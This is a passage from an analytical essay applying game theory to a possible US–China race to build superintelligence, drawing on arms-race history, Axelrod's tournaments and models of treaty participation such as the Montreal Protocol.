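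Jervis thought that the armies would have rushed to their own trenches if they had understood the power of the defence. War might still have come, but without the same pressure to strike first. In the same crisis, these governments were far less hasty at sea, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it foolish to attack a fleet in port. When war broke out, each navy prepared to defend itself.

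The case of 1914 is disputed. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, denied that Germany's leaders misjudged modern war or attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, a better understanding of machine guns would not have prevented the war. Jervis admitted that his theory could not easily explain why the powers had avoided war in several earlier crises, when they held much the same beliefs. But Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, tested the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and concluded that it explained a wide range of cases.

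Governments can also mistake an aggressive state for a frightened one. In the 1930s, British leaders who blamed the First World War partly on needless fear treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. An aggressive state will take advantage of the reassurance that works on a frightened one.

### Races that both sides prefer

Some arms races may be Deadlocks. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson in the 1985 *World Politics* symposium, starts from the idea that different patterns of preferences drive different arms races. It examines how states can calm a race by acting alone, bargaining tacitly or negotiating, using examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not end in war.

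Whether a government should make a unilateral concession depends on which game it is playing. In a Stag Hunt, a concession may reassure the other side enough that it cooperates. In a one-round Prisoners' Dilemma, the other side will exploit the concession, and in a Deadlock, it will accept the concession and keep racing.

It is hard to know how many historical arms races were Deadlocks, because states can race even when both would prefer mutual restraint. *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists other obstacles, including poor intelligence, misinterpretation, leaders who do not fully control their own side, and deliberate misrepresentation. A government that prefers to race still has good reason to say it wants a deal, since saying so pleases its allies and may persuade its rival to slow down.

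### From Prisoners' Dilemma to Stag Hunt

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). According to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), competitors in that model choose how careful to be, and care slows them down. They take the least care when they are nearly level. Knowing a lot about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, because a competitor can see when taking less care could win the race. The model assumes that a catastrophe is never worse for a state than complete defeat by its rival, so it excludes governments that fear the technology more than they fear each other.

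In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the case for racing is self-defeating. They accepted its two assumptions for the sake of argument: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then derived three dangers of racing from these assumptions.

- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project first. It would hold off if it did not grasp what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It would also hold off if it never discovered the project, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres, or if it expected to win, which would mean a race too close to leave any time for safety.
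- **Loss of control.** A decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with slow progress or interrupt it. A fast jump also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.
- **Concentrated power.** A system that could overpower other countries would also let the few people who control it overpower their own.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman described the situation as a trust dilemma, their term for a Stag Hunt. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine. They concluded that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

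Another example in the same paper is less encouraging. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. This is still a Stag Hunt, but cooperation requires excellent verification. The example leaves out war and domestic tyranny, so the paper's optimistic conclusion depends heavily on how seriously governments take those two dangers.

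Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reached a similar result in *Against racing to AGI* by starting from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume and revising one payoff at each step. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive task.

| Step | CC | DC | DD | CD | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoners' Dilemma |
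| A race is more dangerous than advocates admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoners' Dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag Hunt |

Only the order of the numbers matters. To change the game, something must lower the value of winning alone or raise the value of mutual restraint. Making a mutual race more dangerous does neither, so a state still does better by racing against a rival that holds back. The final step raises the value of mutual restraint, partly on the assumption that cooperation reduces the risks, so it depends on cooperation working fairly well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race. They thought such certainty unrealistic, because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

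### A model with numbers

The 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues shows more precisely where the game changes. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Two states each choose to race or to pause, and four variables set their payoffs:

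- **The capability gap** is how far one state leads the other.
- **The winner's advantage** (W) runs from 0, when the loser suffers nothing, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence** (C) falls on both states, whichever of them built it. A value of 1 means that losing control would be as bad as winning safely would be good.
- **Technological uncertainty** (σ) is how far luck, rather than capability, decides who wins.

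Safety slows a state down. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses and still wins causes none. If s is a state's own level of safety and r is its rival's (1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race), its expected payoff is:

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the model's formulas give the racer an 82% chance. When C is 1, the lone racer's expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. If both pause, each state's expected payoff is only 0.50, so each is tempted to race.

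| Cost of losing control | CC | DC | DD | CD | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoners' Dilemma |
| C = 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Stag Hunt |
| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony: each pauses whatever the other does |

The rows differ only in C, the perceived cost of losing control. The Prisoners' Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt when C passes about 1.6, because racing alone is no longer worth the risk. Above about 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. When C is 3, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 48% likely to pause, so its choice depends a good deal on how much it trusts its rival.

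The model produces several named worlds. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the state behind it races.

Subversion can prevent a deal between unequal rivals, even when two equal states with the same fear of catastrophe could have reached one. If C stays at 3 but one state has a lead that would let it win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the leader still prefers to pause. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing alone, which raises its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.15.

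Roussel and colleagues also made the strong assumptions that a mutual pause removes all risk and delays no benefits, and that one of the two states still builds superintelligence afterwards. Under these assumptions, both states always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so Deadlock cannot occur. Real states may have the same preference, but the model is not evidence that they do. A government that wants the economic benefits of AI soon might see a long pause as a serious loss. A 2026 model from RAND, an American research organisation, does include the returns that states earn along the way, and their beliefs about costs and how soon AGI will arrive.

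### Three reasons why governments might still race

A government might think the risk is low. The 15% figure is an assumption, although surveys of AI researchers influenced it. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, while median estimates for extinction itself are often around 5%. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, the cost at which the equal states in the example stop being tempted would rise from about 1.6 to about 2.9.

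The model puts the value of a safe defeat no lower than zero, but a government might consider losing to its rival exactly as bad as catastrophe. With two equal states and the other numbers unchanged, the game then remains a Prisoners' Dilemma however high C goes, because a pause still leaves each side with a 50% chance of the worst outcome. A pause that ends in one side's victory would not satisfy such a government. It might accept an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence at all, or one that shares control of it.

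It therefore matters how decisive a victory would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave several reasons to doubt that it would be decisive. AI may improve in small steps, so a state would have to be many steps ahead to dominate. Rivals can steal a leading model, and by common estimates AI companies reached only level two or three on a five-level scale of security against such theft. Rivals can also sabotage data centres. AI that improves itself could produce a large lead quickly, but it would also make loss of control more likely.

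Askell and colleagues pointed out that AI development may have no finish line, in which case companies compete to stay ahead rather than to win once and for all. This argument is plausible, but a government can fear a rival gaining a decisive advantage even if it thinks that unlikely.

Finally, the two governments may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose that both put C at 2, but one thinks racing carries a 15% risk and the other thinks 5%. With equal capability and winner-takes-all stakes, the more worried government has the preferences of a Stag Hunt and would pause if it trusted its rival. The less worried one has the preferences of a Prisoners' Dilemma and would race in any case. The worried government, knowing this, would race too. Both would also race if both were worried but each wrongly thought the other was not. Better information could make a deal possible in that case, but if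 the governments really disagree about the risk, the less worried one would have to change its mind.

### What governments seem to believe

Roussel and colleagues argued that fear of losing control is rising. They cited the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. Their examples of government action were the Bletchley Declaration, the AI safety institutes that several countries founded, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results.

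This is weak evidence about what governments believe now. Polls measure public opinion, and the Future of Life Institute did some of the polling itself. Most of the official actions date from 2023 and 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and a month later the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement.

Some American documents favor racing instead. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited both as signs that racing had influential supporters.

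There is less evidence that China is racing to build AGI. In a 2025 study, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment supported that claim. If he was right, American policy at the time rested partly on a mistaken belief about China, and acting on such a belief can push China into racing.

Trump's and Xi's statements around their autumn 2026 summits are newer evidence, but we can learn little about preferences from public statements. As Jervis observed, a state that wants its rival to cooperate should play down what it would gain by cheating and exaggerate what it would gain from a deal. A government that fears superintelligence would therefore talk much like one that only wants its rival to slow down. A government would be more convincing if it made a real sacrifice by restraining its own developers.

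## Repetition and retaliation

States in a Prisoners' Dilemma may still cooperate if they expect to meet again, because each can retaliate later if the other cheats now. Whether that threat deters cheating depends on the payoffs, how much each state cares about later rounds, and how quickly the other side notices.

### How much the future has to matter

The harshest threat, called a grim trigger, is also the easiest to calculate. Each state cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) uses this threat to model how states enforce an agreement. Fearon chose it for convenience, and few governments would keep retaliating forever.

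Let δ (delta) be the weight that a state puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It combines the chance that there will be a next round with how much the state values a payoff then relative to the same payoff now. A government that sees a 90% chance of another round, and values a payoff in that round at 90% of the same payoff now, has a δ of 0.81. A payoff two rounds away counts for δ², and so on. A payoff of x in every round is therefore worth x + δx + δ²x + …, which adds up to x/(1 − δ).

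A state that keeps the agreement gets CC in every round. A state that cheats gets DC once and DD in every round after that. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

CC/(1 − δ) ≥ DC + δDD/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (DC − CC)/(DC − DD).

The top of the fraction is what a state gains by cheating, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls once the other side retaliates. If DC is 5, CC is 3 and DD is 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. With a δ of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and cheating only 14. With a δ of 0.3, cheating is worth about 5.4 and keeping the agreement about 4.3, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter cheating.

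All this assumes that the other side retaliates in the next round. If retaliation takes D rounds, the cheater collects DC in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^D ≥ (DC − CC)/(DC − DD). The threshold for δ is the old ratio raised to the power 1/D.

| Rounds before retaliation begins | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Fearon derived the same condition for continuous time and pointed out that nobody would gain by cheating if others could detect it and respond instantly. Better monitoring can therefore make up for some impatience.

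Each state also has its own threshold. Suppose a deal gives one state 4 for mutual restraint and the other 2, with the remaining payoffs unchanged. The first state needs a δ of only 0.25 and the second needs 0.75, so the deal is only as reliable as the state with the worse terms.

The argument also depends on the players not knowing which round will be the last. As Axelrod explained in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, both players defect in a known last round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since they will defect then whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An AI pause with a fixed end date, such as the 2040 date in Plan A, has a milder form of this weakness, because the United States and China would still have to deal with each other in 2041.

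### Axelrod's tournaments

Under a grim trigger, a single mistaken defection ends cooperation for good. Around 1980 Axelrod looked for a better strategy by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, a program scored 5 for defecting while the other cooperated, 3 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected and 0 for cooperating while the other defected. The program with the highest average score won.

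The first tournament had 14 entries. The winner was Tit for Tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament, with 63 programs. Tit for Tat won again, although the new entrants knew it had won the first.

Tit for Tat cannot outscore its opponent in any match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won on average score across all matches because it drew most of the other programs into steady cooperation. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it starts no unnecessary conflict, retaliates when provoked, forgives once the other side cooperates again, and behaves in a way that is easy to read. He had expected that it would be wise to be slow to anger, and was surprised by the value of prompt retaliation. A player that ignores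 defections teaches its opponent that it can gain by defecting. He advised the superpowers to respond early and moderately to small probes of an arms agreement, before the probes added up to something that would need a dangerous response.

Tit for Tat's forgiveness, however, lets the other player alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn. This beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least (DC − CC)/(CC − CD), which is 2/3 with Axelrod's payoffs. Tit for Tat therefore requires the other player to be more patient than a grim trigger does.

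In the second tournament, each move had a 0.35% chance of being the last, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.997, more than high enough to sustain cooperation. Few governments could count on interactions that likely to continue, especially with a technology that changes every few months.

Axelrod found a real case of this kind of cooperation in the trenches of the First World War. The same small units faced each other for long periods, and they often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. In the summer of 1915 one soldier remarked how easy it would be to shell the road where the enemy's ration wagons passed. His side mostly left the road alone, because the enemy would have retaliated by cutting off their rations too. The soldiers kept such truces against the orders of their own high commands, and they did not need to like or trust each other to do so.

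### Errors, generosity and newcomers

Tit for Tat's reputation partly reflects which programs it played against. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving program code to run on modern computers and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won another 31%. The program that had come second dropped to twelfth. Its code contained a bug, but Knight and colleagues could not tell whether the bug had affected the original result.

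They also found that the programs cooperated in an unusually high 75% of their moves, probably because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with Tit for Tat. A simple reciprocating strategy is hard to outperform in such a field.

Tit for Tat copes badly with mistakes. Suppose that two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperation. They then take turns defecting until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long enough match, even rare errors lower their average payoff from 3 to 2.25 per round.

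When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of coming out wrong, cooperation among the original programs fell to 65% and Tit for Tat lost its place at the top. Borufsen's program, which is close to Tit for Tat but can escape from alternating and mutual defection, came tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. Knight and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison is a little unfair, because the programmers would have prepared for errors if the rules had included them.

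One remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous Tit for Tat forgives about a third of them, chosen at random. With Axelrod's payoffs, forgiving more than that would let a patient opponent profit from defecting. When Knight and colleagues added later strategies to the original entries, Generous Tit for Tat and another generous variant both finished above Tit for Tat, even without errors.

In a much larger tournament, with 272 programs, most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had trained by machine learning. These cooperated with each other and exploited weaker programs. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. Axelrod had advised players not to be envious or too clever, but later evidence suggests that a little envy and some cleverness can help when opponents vary more.

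In *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), García and van Veelen showed that no strategy in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma is evolutionarily stable, which means that some small group of newcomers can always do at least as well as the established population. For example, unconditional cooperators can join a population of Tit for Tat players and do as well as everyone else. If enough of them join, defectors can move in and exploit them. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), they argued that populations keep moving between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. That contradicts Axelrod's picture of a ratchet, in which cooperation based on reciprocity does not slip back once established.

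The finding about errors is probably the most practical one for an agreement on AI. Inspectors might mistake a permitted training run for a forbidden one, or a company might cross a limit without its government's knowledge. If two governments retaliated for every suspected violation, they could go on punishing each other over a mistake. Sometimes choosing not to retaliate would help, but governments can safely do this only if one unanswered violation does limited harm.

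### Cooperation is never the only equilibrium

Restraint can last when δ meets this condition, but it is not guaranteed. If a state expects its rival to defect in every round, its best response is to do the same, no matter how patient it is. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing course alone.

Under the folk theorem, a more general result in game theory, players who are patient enough can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. For example, one state could cooperate in every round while the other defected in every fourth. With Axelrod's payoffs, the first would average 2.25 and the second 3.5, and the first might still accept this because a breakdown in cooperation would leave it with 1 per round. A long future therefore makes many deals possible, but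 it also gives states more reason to bargain hard over which one they get.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016) pooled data from many laboratory studies and found that people cooperate more when δ is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but that this is often not enough. Their earlier study, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2007), found that as players gained experience, cooperation declined where it could not be an equilibrium but did not always grow where it could. Players did learn to cooperate when the payoff to cooperation and the weight of the future were both high enough. Governments that barely clear the equilibrium threshold should therefore expect difficulty cooperating.

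### From computer programs to governments

In their closing essay to the 1985 symposium, Axelrod and Keohane named four things that make the shadow of the future effective: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others have done, and quick feedback when they change course. The formula reflects three of them. Long horizons raise δ, quick feedback shortens the delay D, and regular stakes keep the temptation to cheat from jumping. If DC rises from 5 to 15 in one exceptional round, the δ needed in that round rises from 0.5 to 0.86, so a rival may keep an agreement for years and then break it when the gain from cheating is unusually large. The fourth, reliable information, limits the errors that set off needless retaliation.

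Regular stakes may be the hardest of the four to get in AI. A trade ministry can roughly estimate what next year's tariffs will be worth, but nobody can do that for the next large training run, particularly if the resulting model could speed up AI research.

In *Anarchy, egoism, and third images*, a review of Axelrod's book, Gowa (1986) questioned whether lessons from the tournaments apply to states. The tournaments matched two equal players, while world politics has many players, which makes retaliation harder to direct at a particular state, and some are far stronger than the rest. Gowa thought American power remained important for understanding postwar economic relations among the Western countries, which reciprocity between equals would not explain.

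She also suspected that conflicts between states are deeper than Axelrod's payoffs imply. A state may want to finish ahead of its rival, and she quoted an article by Roy Behr to point out that Tit for Tat "can never win" in that sense. Axelrod answered that the payoffs already include whatever a player feels about the other's gains. He conceded that a player who cares only about the difference in scores should always defect.

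The "third image" in Gowa's title is Waltz's term for explanations that begin with the international system. She thought such explanations could miss what happened within each side. The sociologist Tony Ashworth, whose research on the trenches Axelrod had used, traced the truces partly to informal ties among the soldiers, including ties with the enemy. Similarly, some arms races may continue because domestic support for weapons is so strong that the game is a Deadlock, which repetition cannot solve.

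The trench case fits awkwardly with a theory about states, because the soldiers who cooperated were defying the states they fought for. An AI agreement would have nearly the opposite weakness, since governments would sign it but companies that might not want it would have to carry it out. But Gowa's critique weakens the theory less when two roughly equal powers face each other, as Washington and Moscow did over missiles. The United States and China are closer to that situation in AI than most pairs of states are on most other issues.

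### When one move can end the game

All these calculations assume that the victim of a defection can still retaliate. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance past an agreed limit. If it leaves the victim too weak to respond, the state that broke out has no retaliation to fear in later rounds, and the shadow of the future would not deter it when deterrence is most needed.

Suppose δ is 0.9, the payoffs are the same as before, and a successful breakout yields 5 in every round from then on. A failed breakout yields 5 once, followed by mutual racing.

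- Restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.
- A decisive breakout is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50.
- A failed breakout is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 14.

If p is the chance that the breakout is decisive, restraint is at least as good as breaking out when 30 ≥ 50p + 14(1 − p), or when p is no higher than 16/36 (about 44%).

Patience no longer helps much, because a patient state also puts more value on permanent victory. Even a state that valued the future as much as the present would break out if it thought its chance of decisive success was above 50%. A harsher response to a failed breakout helps more. If it left the cheating state with 0 per round instead of 1, the limit would rise from 44% to 56%.

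The result depends heavily on what dominance is worth.

| Payoff per round after a decisive breakout | Restraint pays if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 3 (no better than mutual restraint) | 89% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 9% |

Fear of the rival lowers these limits. In the earlier case where dominance is worth 5, suppose a state sees a 5% chance after each round that its rival will break out and leave it with nothing forever. Restraint is then worth only about 21, and the state would itself break out if it thought its chance of success was above roughly 19%. Its rival can reason the same way, so a small suspicion on both sides can end an agreement that would otherwise have held.

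### Could a lead in AI become permanent?

Advocates of racing to build AGI believe that the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstructed the argument, whoever controls AGI could automate most or all labour, including scientific research. This would speed up economic and technological progress, and the resulting superiority would lead to military superiority. If AI also improved AI, a short lead could quickly grow into a long one.

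Each link in this chain is open to doubt. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that countries could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many weapons such as drones, and as long as robotics lags behind, a country with an excellent model could still have to wait for its factories to build them.

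The lead may be hard to keep. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, the leader has to work harder for each advance than the countries following it. Followers can also train models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation, without breaking into the leader's systems. But an AI that found much more efficient training methods could escape these diminishing returns, at least for a while. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a lead would last, which seems right.

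Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to domination, because a country that can still destroy the winner's cities has not been disarmed. AI might weaken that protection by making submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, or by helping an attacker disable the systems that control them. Even the belief that a rival has these capabilities could destabilize deterrence.

Victory might also be worth less than its advocates suppose. Even a government in full control of its AGI would face the danger that someone misused the system or that a later, more powerful one escaped control. A less valuable victory would correspond to the higher rows in the table above, where restraint is easier to sustain.

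These doubts make it more likely that a country that falls behind in AI will still be able to respond. If it can, the United States and China would be back in a repeated game, where reciprocity could work. But each government acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. That estimate should also depend on how soon the other side would notice a breakout and whether it could still respond in time.

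Governments have good reasons to protect their leading models from theft, including by criminals and terrorists. But this protection also makes a lead more likely to last, so a rival may see it as preparation for a breakout.

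## The number of states and free riding

Retaliation is simplest against a single opponent, but most international problems involve more than two states. Oye gave three reasons cooperation becomes harder as the number of states grows.

The more states are involved, the harder it is for them to identify their common interests and agree on terms. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow mainly had to understand each other, whereas in July 1914 each government had to guess the intentions of several others at once. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, misreads what others do, or is too weak at home to carry out a threat.

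Retaliation also becomes harder to target as the number of states grows. Oye imagined a prisoner's dilemma with twenty prisoners instead of two, in which a confession by any one of them could convict them all. If one confesses and the others respond by confessing in the next round, they punish those who kept quiet along with the one who talked, and cooperation may collapse. The alliances of 1914 had the same problem, because retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all.

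### The sanctioning problem

Axelrod and Keohane called this difficulty the sanctioning problem and described three forms of it.

Sometimes the victim cannot tell who defected. After a bomb killed American marines in Lebanon in 1983, the United States could not be certain who was responsible. The only state it could plausibly blame, Syria, denied involvement. Retaliating against Syria might have widened the conflict without punishing the bombers.

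In other cases the victim knows who is responsible but cannot reach them. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern European trading towns, could not punish the English privateers who robbed its ships. It retaliated instead against English merchants in its own towns, and the quarrel escalated.

Even when retaliation is possible, each victim may leave it to the others. Britain's devaluation of the pound in 1931 hurt many countries, but no single government had enough reason to spend its own resources on changing British policy.

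An AI agreement with twenty members could have trouble identifying and punishing violators. A company might train a forbidden model in a rented data centre under another firm's name. Cutting off chips to the country responsible would hurt its hospitals and universities as well as the company. Each member would also prefer that another member impose the embargo and lose the sales.

One remedy is to split the large game into smaller ones. Axelrod and Keohane take an example from Charles Lipson's study of the debt crisis that began in 1982, when Mexico could no longer pay its lenders. Hundreds of banks had lent money to governments in Latin America and elsewhere. As a group, the banks did best by lending a little more so that the debtors would not default, but each small bank did best by collecting its repayments and leaving the new lending to others. The largest banks therefore formed committees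 to negotiate with the debtors and pressed the smaller banks to contribute. They could do this because the smaller banks dealt with them regularly and depended on them for other business.

Governments could organise an AI agreement in a similar way. If the United States took responsibility for American developers and China for Chinese ones, each would have one other government to monitor, and each could use its own laws against a company that broke the rules.

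Oye warned that reducing the number of states in a deal usually reduces the gains and can hurt those left out. When other countries made exclusive trade deals in the 1930s, Britain responded by securing preferential access to its empire and trying to undermine the rival deals.

### How many states will join a treaty

A state free rides when it benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asked how many states would join a treaty if nobody could force them to.

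In the simplest version of the model, each of N identical states decides whether to restrain itself. A state that does so loses c, and every state, including that one, gains b. Because b is smaller than c, no state would restrain itself alone. But N × b is larger than c, so every state would be better off if they all restrained themselves.

In an example with ten states, each state that holds back gives up c = 10 and provides a benefit of b = 3 to every state, including itself. If all ten hold back, each receives 30 and gives up 10, which leaves it with 20. A state that drops out while the others continue loses 3 in benefits but keeps the 10 it would have given up.

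Barrett assumed that a treaty's members choose together what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses for itself.

| Members holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

Three members would lose by holding back, so they would not do it, but four would gain. None of the four would leave, because the remaining three would then stop holding back and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. A fifth state would not join, because it gets 12 outside and would get only 5 inside. So exactly four states join. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than c/b, which here is 10/3.

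The six outsiders do much better than the four members, and the ten states together gain 80 out of a possible 200. Raising the benefit of restraint makes this shortfall worse.

| Benefit to each state (b) | States that join | Total gain | Possible total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

When b is 6, two members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, so a third state can stay out and the two will still cooperate. When b is 1.05, restraint pays only if all ten states take part, so all ten do, but they gain almost nothing. Barrett concluded that a voluntary treaty can achieve full cooperation among all the world's states only when they have little to gain from it. He also formally proved an older conjecture by the economist Mancur Olson, that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but added that what counts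 as small depends on the problem, so a treaty could hold with 150 members on one problem and fail with three on another.

Repeating the game does not remove the limit on how many states will cooperate. Suppose that ten patient states adopt a grim trigger, so that if one defects once, the other nine will defect forever. Each of the nine would get 17 by overlooking the defection and nothing by punishing it, so they would want to renegotiate, and a state thinking of defecting knows this. Barrett showed that when states can renegotiate, repetition sustains full cooperation among at most (b + c)/b states. With these numbers that is 4.3, so the limit is again four.

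Barrett also distinguished joining a treaty from obeying it. International law requires states to obey the treaties they have joined, but nothing requires them to join. In the model, keeping members from leaving is harder than keeping them from cheating. A treaty that keeps its members can also deter cheating, because cheating can harm the other members no more than leaving can.

### What the Montreal Protocol changed

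Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every country benefits from an intact ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so the problem seems to invite free riding. Yet every UN member is now a party to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs that 24 countries negotiated in 1987. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. Projections in the Wikipedia article *Montreal Protocol* show the ozone layer returning to its 1980 level by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

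The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) restricted trade with states that stayed out. As later amended, it required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs from non-members, and to offer no new subsidies or credit for exporting plants that make CFCs to them. A non-member was exempt from the trade bans if it satisfied the members that it fully complied with the same limits. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) presents such rules as both an incentive to join and a guard against free riding.

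Suppose we add a trade penalty to the earlier example, so that an outsider loses 1 in trade for every state in the treaty. A state still saves 7 overall by not restraining itself, but if the other nine states have joined, it loses 9 in trade, so it joins too. If only four have joined, it loses 4 and stays out. Once eight states have joined, the other two do better inside, but a treaty with four members can stay at that size. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) found that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game of this kind.

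A minimum participation clause can help states reach the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it, so early members did not have to bear the costs alone. Most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, which suggested to Barrett that the clauses mainly help states coordinate.

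Poorer countries needed help as well as pressure. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay compliance for ten years. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund for these countries, and accepted that their ability to comply would depend on money and technology from richer ones. A country that received too little help could notify the other parties that it was unable to comply, and they could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider its case.

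It is hard to say how much these provisions contributed to the protocol's success, because the problem was unusually easy. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* cites reasonable substitutes for CFCs, strong scientific agreement, and benefits that outweighed the costs for most countries. Barrett argued that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. For those countries b was larger than c, so they were close to harmony. Negotiators still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members, and the payments and trade bans addressed those problems.

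### Climate clubs

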